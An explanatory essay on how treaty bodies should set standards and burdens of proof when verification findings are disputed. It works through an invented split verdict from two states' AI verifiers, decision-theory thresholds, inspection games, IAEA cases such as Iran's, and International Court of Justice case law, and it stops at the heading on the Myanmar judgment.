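# Standards and burdens of proof for acting on disputed findings of treaty noncompliance

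## What a disputed finding is and who decides what follows

Arms control treaties and similar agreements usually provide a way to check whether the parties comply. Inspectors visit sites, instruments record what happens there, and some body concludes whether a state has met its obligations. Sometimes the people checking disagree, or the accused state rejects their conclusion and the evidence does not settle the matter. Whoever has to respond must then decide how strong the evidence needs to be before acting, and which side has to prove its case. Courts have long-standing rules on both questions, but treaty bodies often have to work out the answers case by case.

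Suppose two rival states have agreed to declare every very large run of AI training. At a data centre in one of them, the power meters record more electricity than the declared work should have needed. Each state has its own AI verifier, an automated system that examines evidence and judges whether a party complies with the treaty. Both states run their verifiers on the same meter readings, chip inventories and interview transcripts. The accusing state's system returns "violation" and the host state's system returns "compliant". This is a split verdict, and the council that governs the treaty must decide how to respond. It could, for example, ask for more access, declare a breach, impose sanctions or let the matter drop.

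The case is invented. No known treaty relies on AI verifiers, so any claim about how they would work in one is a proposal or an inference. But the council's difficulty is much older than AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has faced versions of it since 1991.

### Detection, finding, consequence

Arguments about such cases often conflate three steps. First, someone detects an irregularity, such as the excess on the power meters. A body with the authority to do so then makes a noncompliance finding, which is a formal decision that the irregularity amounts to a breach. Finally, someone imposes a consequence, ranging from a demand for access to sanctions or military force. Each step can go wrong by itself. The excess on the meters may be real but have an innocent cause, such as a failing cooling plant. A real breach may be too small to deserve more than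 a strongly worded letter. And a state that has plainly committed a serious breach may face no consequences because its allies block them.

In the IAEA system, inspectors detect the irregularity, and the Director General, who heads the agency's staff (the Secretariat), reports it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board decides whether the state is in noncompliance and whether to report the case to the UN Security Council. The Council then decides whether to impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

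Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, defends this division of labour in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), his history of the agency's cases. He approves of the Secretariat's 2003 decision that it need not use the word "non-compliance" in every such report, because this leaves the Board responsible for the declaration and protects the staff's reputation for neutrality. He accepts the political controversy that has surrounded every case, and thinks it is inevitable when governments with divergent interests make the final judgement.

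In Iran's case, these steps took years. Inspectors detected uranium traces at undeclared sites, and the agency investigated them for years. The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that reporting Iran to the Security Council for that breach required another resolution. The Board passed it on 9 September 2026. Twenty-three members voted in favour, three voted against and eight abstained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Sanctions may never follow, because Russia and China opposed the resolution and both hold vetoes on the Council.

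The Board based its finding on Iran's failure to cooperate with the investigation, so one can accept the finding and still be unsure whether Iran had a secret weapons programme. Western officials suspect that the traces could be evidence of a secret programme that ran until 2003, while Iran says that its nuclear programme has always been peaceful.

### Standard of proof and burden of proof

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a body makes a finding or takes a measure. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not reach that standard. A small change to the data centre case shows the difference between the two terms, which people often use interchangeably.

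Suppose a fire has destroyed three weeks of the centre's records, and the surviving evidence makes a violation exactly as likely as compliance. If a treaty requires the accusing state to show that a violation is more likely than not, the accuser fails and the council makes no finding. If a second treaty requires the inspected state to show that compliance is more likely than not, that state fails and the council finds against it. The evidence and the standard are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the burden alone. If technicians then recover a backup that raises the probability of a violation to 70 per cent, the accuser wins under the first treaty. If that treaty required 95 per cent, the accuser would still lose, even though the burden is unchanged.

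The burden of proof decides more cases when the standard of proof is more demanding. With a standard of 95 per cent, neither side can prove its case when the probability of noncompliance is between 5 and 95 per cent, so the outcome depends on which side bears the burden. Most disputed findings presumably fall in that range, since the parties would have less to dispute in a case near either end. A treaty that sets a high standard without assigning the burden therefore leaves open how most of its hard cases should be decided.

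Drafters can also make an accuser's task easier without changing the standard of proof. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that checks might never directly detect a violation by a state that refuses to cooperate with them. They suggest that a treaty could presume from the refusal that the state is in violation, as they say happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or could make the refusal itself a breach. The presumption shifts the burden of proof onto the state, while making refusal a breach leaves the burden with the accuser, who then has to prove only the refusal, which is much easier.

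### Two ways of being wrong

A council deciding on uncertain evidence risks either a false accusation (acting against a compliant state) or a missed violation (failing to act against a state that violated the treaty). As long as the evidence stays the same, reducing the risk of one error usually increases the risk of the other.

If the council acts whenever the power meters record more electricity than expected by some fixed margin, no margin will get every case right, because the readings of compliant and violating data centres overlap. Some compliant data centres will have high readings because the cooling runs badly or a meter drifts. Some violators will have only slightly high readings because they took care to hide the extra work. Lowering the margin from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would catch more of these violators but also accuse more compliant operators. Raising it would do the reverse.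 Neither change has any effect if no actual case falls between the old margin and the new one.

Rules for handling a split verdict involve the same trade-off. If the council acts only when both verifiers return "violation", compliant states are fairly safe, but any state can shield itself by building a lenient verifier. If the council acts on one such verdict, violations are harder to hide, but any state can start proceedings against its rival by building a harsh verifier.

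Better evidence can reduce both errors, so a council has good reason to seek more before it decides. That evidence might come from a second set of meters, interviews with the staff, or a day inside the building. But gathering it takes time, which a state with something to hide can use, and requires access, which the state may refuse.

### Five positions and what divides them

There are five main positions on how sure the council should be before it acts. The first weighs the harm of a false accusation against the harm of a missed violation to set an action threshold, the probability of a violation above which a given measure is justified. The second requires conclusive evidence before any grave measure, such as sanctions or force. The third puts the burden of proof on the inspected state, which loses the dispute if it cannot show that it complied. The fourth sets no threshold in advance and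 leaves the judgement to a political body such as the IAEA Board. The fifth replaces the yes-or-no verdict with graded ones, such as "ambiguous" or "probable violation", each with a proportionate response.

These five approaches address four different questions. Weighing costs and demanding conclusive evidence are both views about the standard of proof, while the duty to show compliance concerns the burden. Relying on a political body settles who decides, and grading changes what the verifier reports. A treaty could sensibly combine several of them, for instance by demanding conclusive evidence before sanctions while expecting the inspected state to explain an odd meter reading. Their supporters do disagree on three points.

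The right threshold for acting depends partly on how often disputed findings turn out to be wrong. If nearly every accused state was in fact cheating, a low threshold does little harm and a demand for conclusive evidence mostly protects cheats. If a fair share were innocent, a low threshold would do more harm and there would be a stronger case for demanding conclusive evidence. The nuclear record includes few cases. Findlay covers eight countries between 1991 and 2015 and calls each noncompliance case unique, so any error rate drawn from them would be unreliable.

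People also disagree about how much harm each error does. A report to the Security Council exposes a state to sanctions and asset freezes. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the Board's finding of June 2025. The sequence does not prove that the finding led to the strikes, but it is a reason to doubt that findings have no practical effect. Missing a violation can also be dangerous. The IAEA estimates that before the strikes Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. By the agency's yardstick, The Straits Times reports, that is enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further.

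Another question is whether a compliant state can prove that it complies. Iran says it currently cannot. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the Board that American and Israeli air strikes had made safe access for inspectors "materially impossible", the Los Angeles Times reports. This argument has some force for the bombed sites, which inspectors have not been able to enter since June 2025. It is much weaker for the original finding, which predates the war and concerns traces that Iran had years to explain.

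An AI treaty would bring a different difficulty. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: checking that the declared uses of AI chips were what the state said they were, and checking that there were no undeclared uses, including in hidden data centres. A compliant state could in principle open its declared centres to inspection, if it could protect the models and code inside, but it would have no comparable way to show that it has no hidden ones.

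### AI agreements in late 2026

Even for declared centres, engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies for checking compliance. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking, including security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and whistleblower programmes. They expect states to be able to circumvent the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress, whereas whistleblower schemes and staff interviews need relatively little preparation. All six layers gather evidence, and using an AI system to weigh that evidence and return a verdict on a state would be a further step.

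Diplomacy has not advanced as far as the equipment. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held a dialogue on AI within their trade consultations in September 2026, the first under that mechanism. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Washington later that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November. The channel is meant for warnings, and its announced purpose does not include judging compliance, but it still needs a threshold for what gets reported. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that the two governments would first have to make their own companies report serious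 incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is the nearest thing to a rule that the talks have produced, but no written statement released after the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. If one side accused the other of breaking the rule, there would be no published text to judge the accusation against and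 no agreed body to hear it.

Trump has said that both he and Xi want AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, though VOA also quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The two governments set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's UDN. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, saw room for such discussions but thought an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

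## Setting the threshold by the costs of the two errors

The council can use decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, to calculate how sure it should be before acting. Supporters of this approach set the standard of proof by weighing the harm of false accusations against the harm of missed violations.

John Kaplan, an American law professor, applied this reasoning to trials in his 1968 article "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process", which compared the expected harm of convicting with the expected harm of acquitting. According to the course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, wanting the truth does not settle how sure jurors should be before they convict, because they can go wrong in two ways and may think one much worse. Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court cited the article in 1970, in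 *In re Winship*, a case about proof in criminal trials. In a passage reprinted in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996), he wrote that the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors. Günther (2026) defends the approach in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, arguing that judges should minimise what he calls expected justice costs.

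### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that the accused state violated the treaty. F is the added cost of acting against a compliant state, and M is the added cost of not acting against a violator. If the council acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does not act, its expected cost is p × M. Acting is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the case whenever p is above

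p* = F / (F + M)

This is the action threshold. Kaplan wrote it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one.

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50 per cent, which matches the usual "more likely than not" standard in American civil cases. It rises to 91 per cent if a false accusation costs ten times as much as a missed violation, and falls to 9 per cent if the reverse is true. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012) uses this to criticise the common argument that criminal trials need a stricter standard because more is at stake. Higher stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse, and multiplying both costs by the same factor does not change the threshold.

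F and M are differences between outcomes, which is why their definitions include the word "added". Suppose an illegal training run would do 100 units of harm and sanctions would prevent 30. M is at most 30, because the other 70 would occur with or without sanctions. If sanctions would prevent nothing and would also drive the violator out of the treaty, M is negative, and even complete certainty that a violation occurred would not justify sanctions.

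O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applies the same rule to a government deciding whether to accuse a treaty partner. The government assigns a value to each of four outcomes (accusing or not accusing a partner that has cheated or complied) and accuses when the expected value of accusing is higher than that of not accusing. F and M are the differences in value between the right and wrong decisions in each case.

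### A split verdict in numbers

In the data centre case, the accusing state's verifier returned "violation" and the host's returned "compliant". The numbers here are invented. Before either verifier reported, the council put the probability of a violation at 5 per cent (the prior probability). Each verifier catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant cases. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

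Of 10,000 such cases, 500 would be violations and 9,500 would be compliant. The accuser's verifier would flag 450 of the violations and 475 of the compliant cases. If the council has only this verifier's report, a flagged case therefore has about a 49 per cent chance of being a violation. The verifier catches nine violations in ten, but compliant cases are so much more common that the 5 per cent it wrongly flags outnumber the violations it catches.

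The host's verifier also flags 405 of the 450 violations and about 24 of the 475 compliant cases, so when both verifiers flag a case, it is a violation about 94 per cent of the time. The verdicts are split in the remaining 45 violations and about 451 compliant cases, so the probability of a violation after a split is about 9 per cent.

Likelihood ratios give the same result and show why it is so low. A flag is 18 times as probable if the state is violating as if it is complying (90 per cent against 5), but a "compliant" verdict is 9.5 times as probable if the state is complying (95 per cent against 10). Together they favour a violation by less than two to one, which raises the council's estimate of the probability of a violation from 5 per cent to only 9.

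By the formula, a split then justifies a measure only if a missed violation would be about ten times as harmful as a false accusation. But if the host built its verifier never to flag its owner, the verifier returns "compliant" whether or not the host is cheating. Its verdict is then not evidence of compliance, and the probability of a violation goes back to 49 per cent. In that case, the council should act if a missed violation would be even slightly more harmful than a false accusation.

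The calculation also assumes that the two verifiers err independently. If both rely on the same faulty power meter, the second flag may only repeat the first one's mistake, and the probability after two flags could be anywhere between 49 and 94 per cent. The later discussion of AI verifiers covers how a council could find out whether a rival's verifier is honest and whether the two systems share their errors.

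How many errors of each kind the council makes depends on its threshold, on how well it tells the guilty from the innocent, and on how many of the accused are guilty. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer, and many lawyers have translated this into a threshold of 91 per cent. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* rejects the translation because a threshold alone does not fix the ratio of errors.

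The invented verifiers illustrate this. With a threshold of 91 per cent, the council acts only when two verifiers flag a violation. In the 10,000 cases, it misses 95 violations and accuses about 24 compliant states, or about four missed violations for each false accusation. If half the cases were violations instead of 5 per cent, the same threshold would lead to 950 missed violations and about 12 false accusations, a ratio of about 76 to one.

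### Different thresholds for different measures

According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Kaplan thought that in any rational system the required probability would vary with the crime and even with the defendant. For a treaty, it would most obviously vary with the measure taken in response. A private protest does very little harm to a compliant state, while sanctions could do great damage. The table applies the formula to four measures, using invented costs in arbitrary units.

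| Measure | F | M | Threshold | Split verdict (9%) | One flag alone (49%) | Two flags (94%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | 1 | 24 | 4% | Act | Act | Act |
| Public noncompliance finding | 10 | 40 | 20% | Do not act | Act | Act |
| Sanctions | 100 | 100 | 50% | Do not act | Do not act | Act |
| Military strike | 4,900 | 100 | 98% | Do not act | Do not act | Do not act |

On these figures, a council facing a split verdict should protest privately and go no further. Whether the evidence is good enough depends on the action being considered, since 9 per cent is enough for a protest but far too little for a public finding.

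Each threshold compares one measure with doing nothing. When the evidence meets several thresholds, the council should choose the measure with the largest expected benefit. After two flags, for example, the expected net benefit is about 89 units for sanctions and about 37 for a public finding.

The table also shows that a small change in the prior can change the decision. One flag alone falls just short of the threshold for sanctions, but if the council had started from a prior of 5.5 per cent instead of 5, the flag would have given 51 per cent and led to sanctions. This is a weakness, because nobody can estimate the chance of a treaty violation that precisely. The usual reply is that close calls matter least, because near the threshold the expected costs of acting and waiting are almost equal (here 51 units for sanctions and 49 for waiting). That is true of the council's total cost, but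 a compliant state could still end up under sanctions because of a difference of half a percentage point in the prior.

### Paying for more evidence

The council can gather more evidence before choosing between acting and waiting. Suppose it can send inspectors into the data centre at a cost of 1 unit, which covers the delay and the risk to the host's trade secrets. Suppose also that the inspectors are as accurate as either verifier and make their errors independently.

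After the split, imposing sanctions at once has an expected cost of about 91 units, and doing nothing has an expected cost of about 9. If the council inspects first and imposes sanctions only if the inspectors find a violation, the expected cost falls to about 6.5, including the inspection. The inspection is therefore worthwhile, and would be at any cost up to about 3.6 units.

An inspection has value only if its result could change what the council does. After two flags, even a free inspection would have no value, because a clean report would still leave a 64 per cent chance of a violation. That is above the 50 per cent threshold, so the council would impose sanctions anyway. If an inspection costs 1 unit, inspecting first is best when the probability of a violation is between about 6 and 90 per cent, which includes both the split verdict and the lone flag.

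Doctors face the same choice between treating, waiting and testing. Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie write in *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making* that formal decision models are often too complicated and slow for the clinic, and they call the threshold method of the physicians Pauker and Kassirer an elegant solution. In O'Neill's example from arms control, a seismic network detects a tremor that could be a nuclear test, and the treaty lets inspectors drill at the site for radioactivity whenever the signal looks suspicious. Drilling would cut false alarms almost to zero, but the system might still miss some explosions.

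### Nitze's test

During the Cold War, American officials used a standard based on the consequences of error, though they did not express it as a formula. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of ground-launched missiles. At the Senate's hearings on the treaty, the former ambassador Paul Nitze said verification was effective if the United States could detect the other side going beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way" in time to respond and deny it the benefit. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005), a review of how Washington judged Soviet compliance, quotes this definition. O'Neill attributes much the same standard to the earlier Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations.

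Nitze's test describes what a verification system must be able to detect and does not settle how sure a government must be in a given case. But both of its conditions concern M. Missing a violation does little harm if the violation has no military significance, and a government loses little by waiting a month if it can still respond effectively then. *Timely inspection and deterrence* expresses the second idea mathematically, with a "critical time" within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to meet its objectives.

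The effect on the threshold can be large. Suppose an inspection will settle the data centre case for certain within a month, and a month's delay in dealing with a real violation does only 5 units of harm. The threshold for imposing sanctions today is then 100/105, or about 95 per cent, and even two flags leave the probability of a violation just below it. If the illegal run would instead finish in a week and do its full 100 units of harm, the threshold drops back to 50 per cent.

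Hafemeister, who worked on these treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, gives examples of violations that were clear but did not matter much. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty limiting missile defences, but it had no significant capacity to help shoot down American missiles. The 1993 US compliance report listed six violations of the INF Treaty. In one, Soviet crews briefly parked missiles outside two sites where they were due to destroy them. In another, Soviet officials refused for ten days to let an American scanner x-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister attributes most of the six to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure.

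By May 1991 the Soviet Union had also destroyed 1,846 missiles under the same treaty. Withdrawing over the parked missiles would have put those reductions at risk, so M was probably negative for withdrawal, and on this reasoning no amount of proof would have justified it.

The Reagan administration took a harder line in public. Its 1985 compliance report, which O'Neill quotes, insisted on strict compliance with every provision. Secretary of State James Baker later took a middle position at the 1992 hearings on START I, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons. He repeated Nitze's definition but added that verification should also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that pose no immediate risk. This broadly fits the cost approach. Ten small breaches may add up to a large one, or may be a way of finding out what the other side will tolerate, so ignoring the pattern can have a greater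 cost than ignoring any single breach.

### Deterrence and lawful activity

Kaplow agrees that the consequences of errors should help set the standard of proof. He compares courts with doctors, who don't decide on surgery just by asking whether a patient is more than 50 per cent likely to be ill. They also consider what the operation would do for a sick patient and to a healthy one. But unlike a doctor's threshold, which does not affect who falls ill, a court's standard of proof affects who breaks the law. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages useful, lawful activities that might lead to a false accusation. Kaplow would set the standard by weighing these two effects, which he finds have almost nothing to do with how likely the particular defendant is to be guilty.

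This is a serious challenge to p*, which treats the state's conduct as fixed and covers only the choice of response. Suppose the council has been imposing sanctions only after two flags and now decides that one is enough. A violator's chance of facing sanctions rises from 81 to 99 per cent, and a compliant state's rises from 0.25 to almost 10 per cent. If the old rule already deterred every state that could be deterred, the new one deters no more. Meanwhile, states may stop running large but legal computing jobs because they fear the meter readings could lead to sanctions.

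Kaplow also shows that a stricter standard can lead to more mistaken findings. If people feel safer from false accusations, more of them do lawful things that sometimes look suspicious, and more innocent cases reach the court. Where investigations start only after harm has occurred, a stricter standard may also weaken deterrence, leading to more harm, more investigations and more chances to blame the wrong person. He claims only that this can plausibly happen, not that it always does.

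Kaplow's own article contains a partial reply. He treats decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a drug or permitting a merger, separately. In those decisions the authority mainly wants to prevent future harm, so the right rule is much closer to the doctor's. Many of the council's decisions are of this kind. When it asks a state to halt a training run or holds up a delivery of chips, it is trying to stop something that may be about to happen, so p* is suitable. Sanctions for a run that finished last year are different, because they are mainly useful for deterring the next one.

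The council could try to include these effects by adding to M the encouragement that other states would take from an unpunished violation, and to F the lawful work that they would abandon after a false accusation. That would make the formula more complete but harder to use. Kaplow concedes that his approach needs evidence that is not readily available, even for domestic courts that hear thousands of cases. A council whose treaty has produced only a few disputes would have even less evidence.

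### When states adapt to the threshold

Game theorists have a related objection, that the prior probability of a violation depends partly on the threshold. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, survey models in which an inspector tests whether a state is complying and the state chooses its conduct with the test in mind. If the host knows that a split verdict will never lead to sanctions, cheating becomes more attractive, so the council's prior of 5 per cent becomes too low once it announces its rule. With a prior of about 35 per cent, a split verdict would be enough to justify sanctions.

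O'Neill works through an example in which a government replaces a poor test with a much better one. The old test catches 30 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 20 per cent of compliant cases, while the new one catches 76 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent. The other side knows about the change, and its probability of cheating falls from 53 to 12 per cent. But the probability that a "guilty" reading is correct also falls, from 63 to 50 per cent, because the government has good reason to doubt that the other side would dare to cheat against the new test.

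The government still does better overall with the new system, under which a reading of "innocent" leaves only a 3 per cent chance of cheating, down from 50 per cent. O'Neill uses the example against Reagan officials who wanted verification to produce unambiguous evidence. It also counts against judging a verifier by how convincing its accusations are.

Other results are just as counterintuitive. Wittman finds in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (1989) that better verification technology leads governments to use it less often. O'Neill finds that, with different values for the outcomes, a better test increases cheating from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent, because the government becomes more cautious about accusing and the other side takes advantage.

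Announcing a threshold and sticking to it removes much of this circularity. Avenhaus and colleagues use the term leadership for this approach, in which the inspector commits to a strategy in advance and the inspected state responds to it. In the games von Stengel (2016) analyses in *Recursive inspection games*, the inspected state cheats with some probability when both sides choose at the same time, but acts legally for as long as inspections remain if the inspector commits to a randomised schedule of inspections.

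But if committing to a threshold deters every violation, every flag that follows is a false alarm. The council must then either punish a state that it has good reason to think innocent or break its promise to punish and weaken the deterrent. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, recognises the temptation to back out and assumes that the inspector resists it, but a council of governments with their own allies and interests may give in.

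Weissenberger also offers a way to decide when to use p*. His model, written at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with nuclear test limits in mind, has three types of partner. One always complies, another always cheats, and a third would like to cheat but complies if the risk of detection is high enough. If the partner is likely enough to be the third type, the inspector should set the threshold to deter cheating. Otherwise the inspector should rely on the prior probabilities, much as p* does. When the partner is very likely to be the type that always complies, verification may hardly be worth the effort.

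I find no reason in these models to discard the formula, but they do limit where it applies.

A council dealing with a past breach by a state that no threshold would have deterred can use p* without adjustment. If it is writing a rule that states will study, it has to consider how they will respond. It should also leave a margin for error, because Weissenberger finds that a threshold only just strict enough to deter can fail badly after a small miscalculation.

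### Whose costs count

Even if the formula is right and two rivals apply it correctly to the same evidence, they may disagree about how harmful each error is. A false accusation mostly hurts the accused state, while a missed violation mostly hurts its rival. In the data centre case, the accusing state might say that a missed violation is 20 times as harmful as a false accusation, which gives a threshold of about 5 per cent and makes the split verdict sufficient for sanctions. The host might say that a false accusation is five times as harmful as a missed violation, which gives a threshold of 83 per cent.

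Rivalry can even turn F negative. A state that competes with the host in AI might gain from sanctions that slow the host down, whether or not the host has cheated. If that state counted only its own costs, then under the formula it should always accuse the host. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* likewise notes that jurors who prefer convicting an innocent defendant to acquitting one should convict regardless of guilt, which makes a threshold meaningless. So F has to include the harm to the accused, and someone other than the accuser has to decide how much that harm counts.

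Governments would probably find it easier to agree on thresholds before there is anyone to accuse. In his well-known paper *Trial by Mathematics*, Laurence Tribe concluded that the usefulness of mathematics in court had been greatly exaggerated and that using it there conflicted with other important values. But he also wrote that one would expect a lawmaker, not the person judging the facts, to use a model like Kaplan's to set standards for the whole system. Treaty negotiators are in roughly the lawmaker's position. Each government knows that it could one day be the accuser or the accused, which gives it some reason to care about both errors. That incentive is weaker for a government that already plans to cheat or expects its rival to.

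Negotiators could bargain directly over the threshold for each measure, without having to quantify the harm from either error. A state that accepted a 50 per cent threshold for sanctions would in effect be treating the two errors as equally harmful.

They would still have to deal with the prior. O'Neill points out that two people can see the same evidence and rationally disagree about whether a state has cheated, because they trusted that state to different degrees beforehand. If the accusing state starts from a prior of 20 per cent, the split verdict raises it to 32 per cent. If the host starts from 1 per cent, the same verdict raises it to 2 per cent. With an agreed threshold of 20 per cent for a public finding, the accuser would consider the evidence sufficient and the host would consider it far from sufficient.

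One way round this is to base the standard on the evidence alone. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that various legal rules can be expressed this way, with liability imposed when the strength of the evidence passes a set level. A treaty could allow sanctions only when the evidence is at least 20 times more probable under violation than under compliance. Two flags from the invented verifiers would pass easily, at 324 times. A lone flag would narrowly fail, at 18 times, and a split would fail at about 2. The rivals would no longer have to agree on how far they trusted each other before the dispute, but they would have to agree on how often each verifier makes mistakes, including the one the other side built.

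## Requiring conclusive evidence before grave measures

If negotiators cannot agree on the harm from wrong decisions, the prior probability of a violation, or error rates, they can more simply write one high standard of proof into the treaty for the gravest measures, such as sanctions and force, and hold every accuser to it. Governments with weaker evidence could still protest or ask for access.

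The best argument for requiring conclusive evidence before grave measures is that they are hard to undo. Nobody could reverse the 2003 invasion of Iraq once the country's alleged weapons programmes turned out not to exist. A council that declines to act can usually still act later if inspectors find better evidence. Sanctions are easier to reverse than military action, but they can still be hard to lift. If the UN Security Council imposes them without an end date, lifting them takes a new resolution. Any permanent member can veto that resolution, including one that wrongly accused the state in the first place.

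A low standard of proof would also favor powerful states, which could act on whichever ambiguous evidence suited them. The states with the most satellites and the largest intelligence services are best able both to find something suspicious about a rival and to act on it. An AI treaty would probably have the same imbalance, since the states best able to verify compliance would often be the ones that gain most from slowing a competitor.

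Weighing the harms of possible errors can also produce a high threshold, such as the 98 per cent for a military strike in the earlier table. But an accuser can lower that threshold by claiming that a missed violation would be catastrophic, until even a split verdict is enough to justify bombing. A fixed standard rules out that argument, which is a drawback if the accuser is right about the catastrophe.

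In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with invented verifiers, a council that acted on two flags missed 95 violations and accused about 24 compliant states. If the council also waits for independent inspectors, as accurate as the verifiers, to find a violation, it accuses about one compliant state but misses about 136 violations. The probability of a violation after all three flags is 99.7 per cent. Given the costs in the earlier table, the stricter rule is worthwhile for a military strike but not for sanctions.

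### The World Court from Corfu to Srebrenica

The International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, has applied a standard of this kind since its first case. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain alleged that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. In its 1949 judgment the Court held that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" required a degree of certainty that the evidence did not reach.

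Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court replied that the presence of mines in Albanian waters did not shift the burden of proof. But a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible for the victim, so the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines there. The Court inferred that Albania knew about the mines, and it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. It did not lower the standard of proof, because it required that such inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

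In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice required the United States to prove the claims it had used to justify naval attacks on Iranian offshore platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States said it had acted in self-defence, blaming Iran for a missile that hit a US-flagged tanker and a mine that damaged an American frigate. Its main evidence on the mine was that other mines moored in the same area had serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines. The Court found this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and it also found the evidence on the missile insufficient. Iran lost its own claim on other grounds.

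The case supports the worry about powerful accusers, since the United States had acted on evidence that a court later found insufficient. It also suggests a limit on what courts can do, because the ruling came 15 years after the second attack.

Higgins (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, voted with the majority but criticised the Court for not stating the standard of proof it applied. She also called on it to treat evidence even-handedly and transparently. States knew that a graver charge needed stronger evidence, but had little guidance on how strong. A treaty council that did not state its standard would create the same problem, and its members could demand more or less evidence to suit the state under review.

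The Court was more explicit in Bosnia's case against Serbia, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007). It required "fully conclusive" evidence both for charges of exceptional gravity and for attributing the acts to the state. Intent to destroy a group distinguishes genocide from other mass crimes, and the Court held that a pattern of conduct would prove that intent only if no other inference was reasonable. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, warns that people often confuse this rule of inference with the standard of proof.

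Bosnia argued that the burden of proof should shift because Serbia had withheld parts of its wartime defence council's records. The Court refused, noting that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, much of it from the UN war crimes tribunal. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* quotes the judgment's rule that "the applicant must establish its case".

Bosnia largely failed to do so. The law firm Akin recounts in *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) that the Court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica but could not attribute it to Serbia. It held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent the genocide and for not cooperating with the tribunal. In 2015 it rejected Croatia's and Serbia's genocide claims against each other. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) concluded that the Court's rules were "structurally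 designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare".

The Court requires less proof when the allegation is less grave. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty "appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". The study *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) also identifies weaker standards in the Court's case law. Under the prima facie standard, one side's evidence settles a point unless the other side rebuts it. Under the preponderance standard, the Court accepts the more probable account. This last standard seems reasonable for a border dispute in which neither state is accused of a serious wrong.

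### The Myanmar judgment

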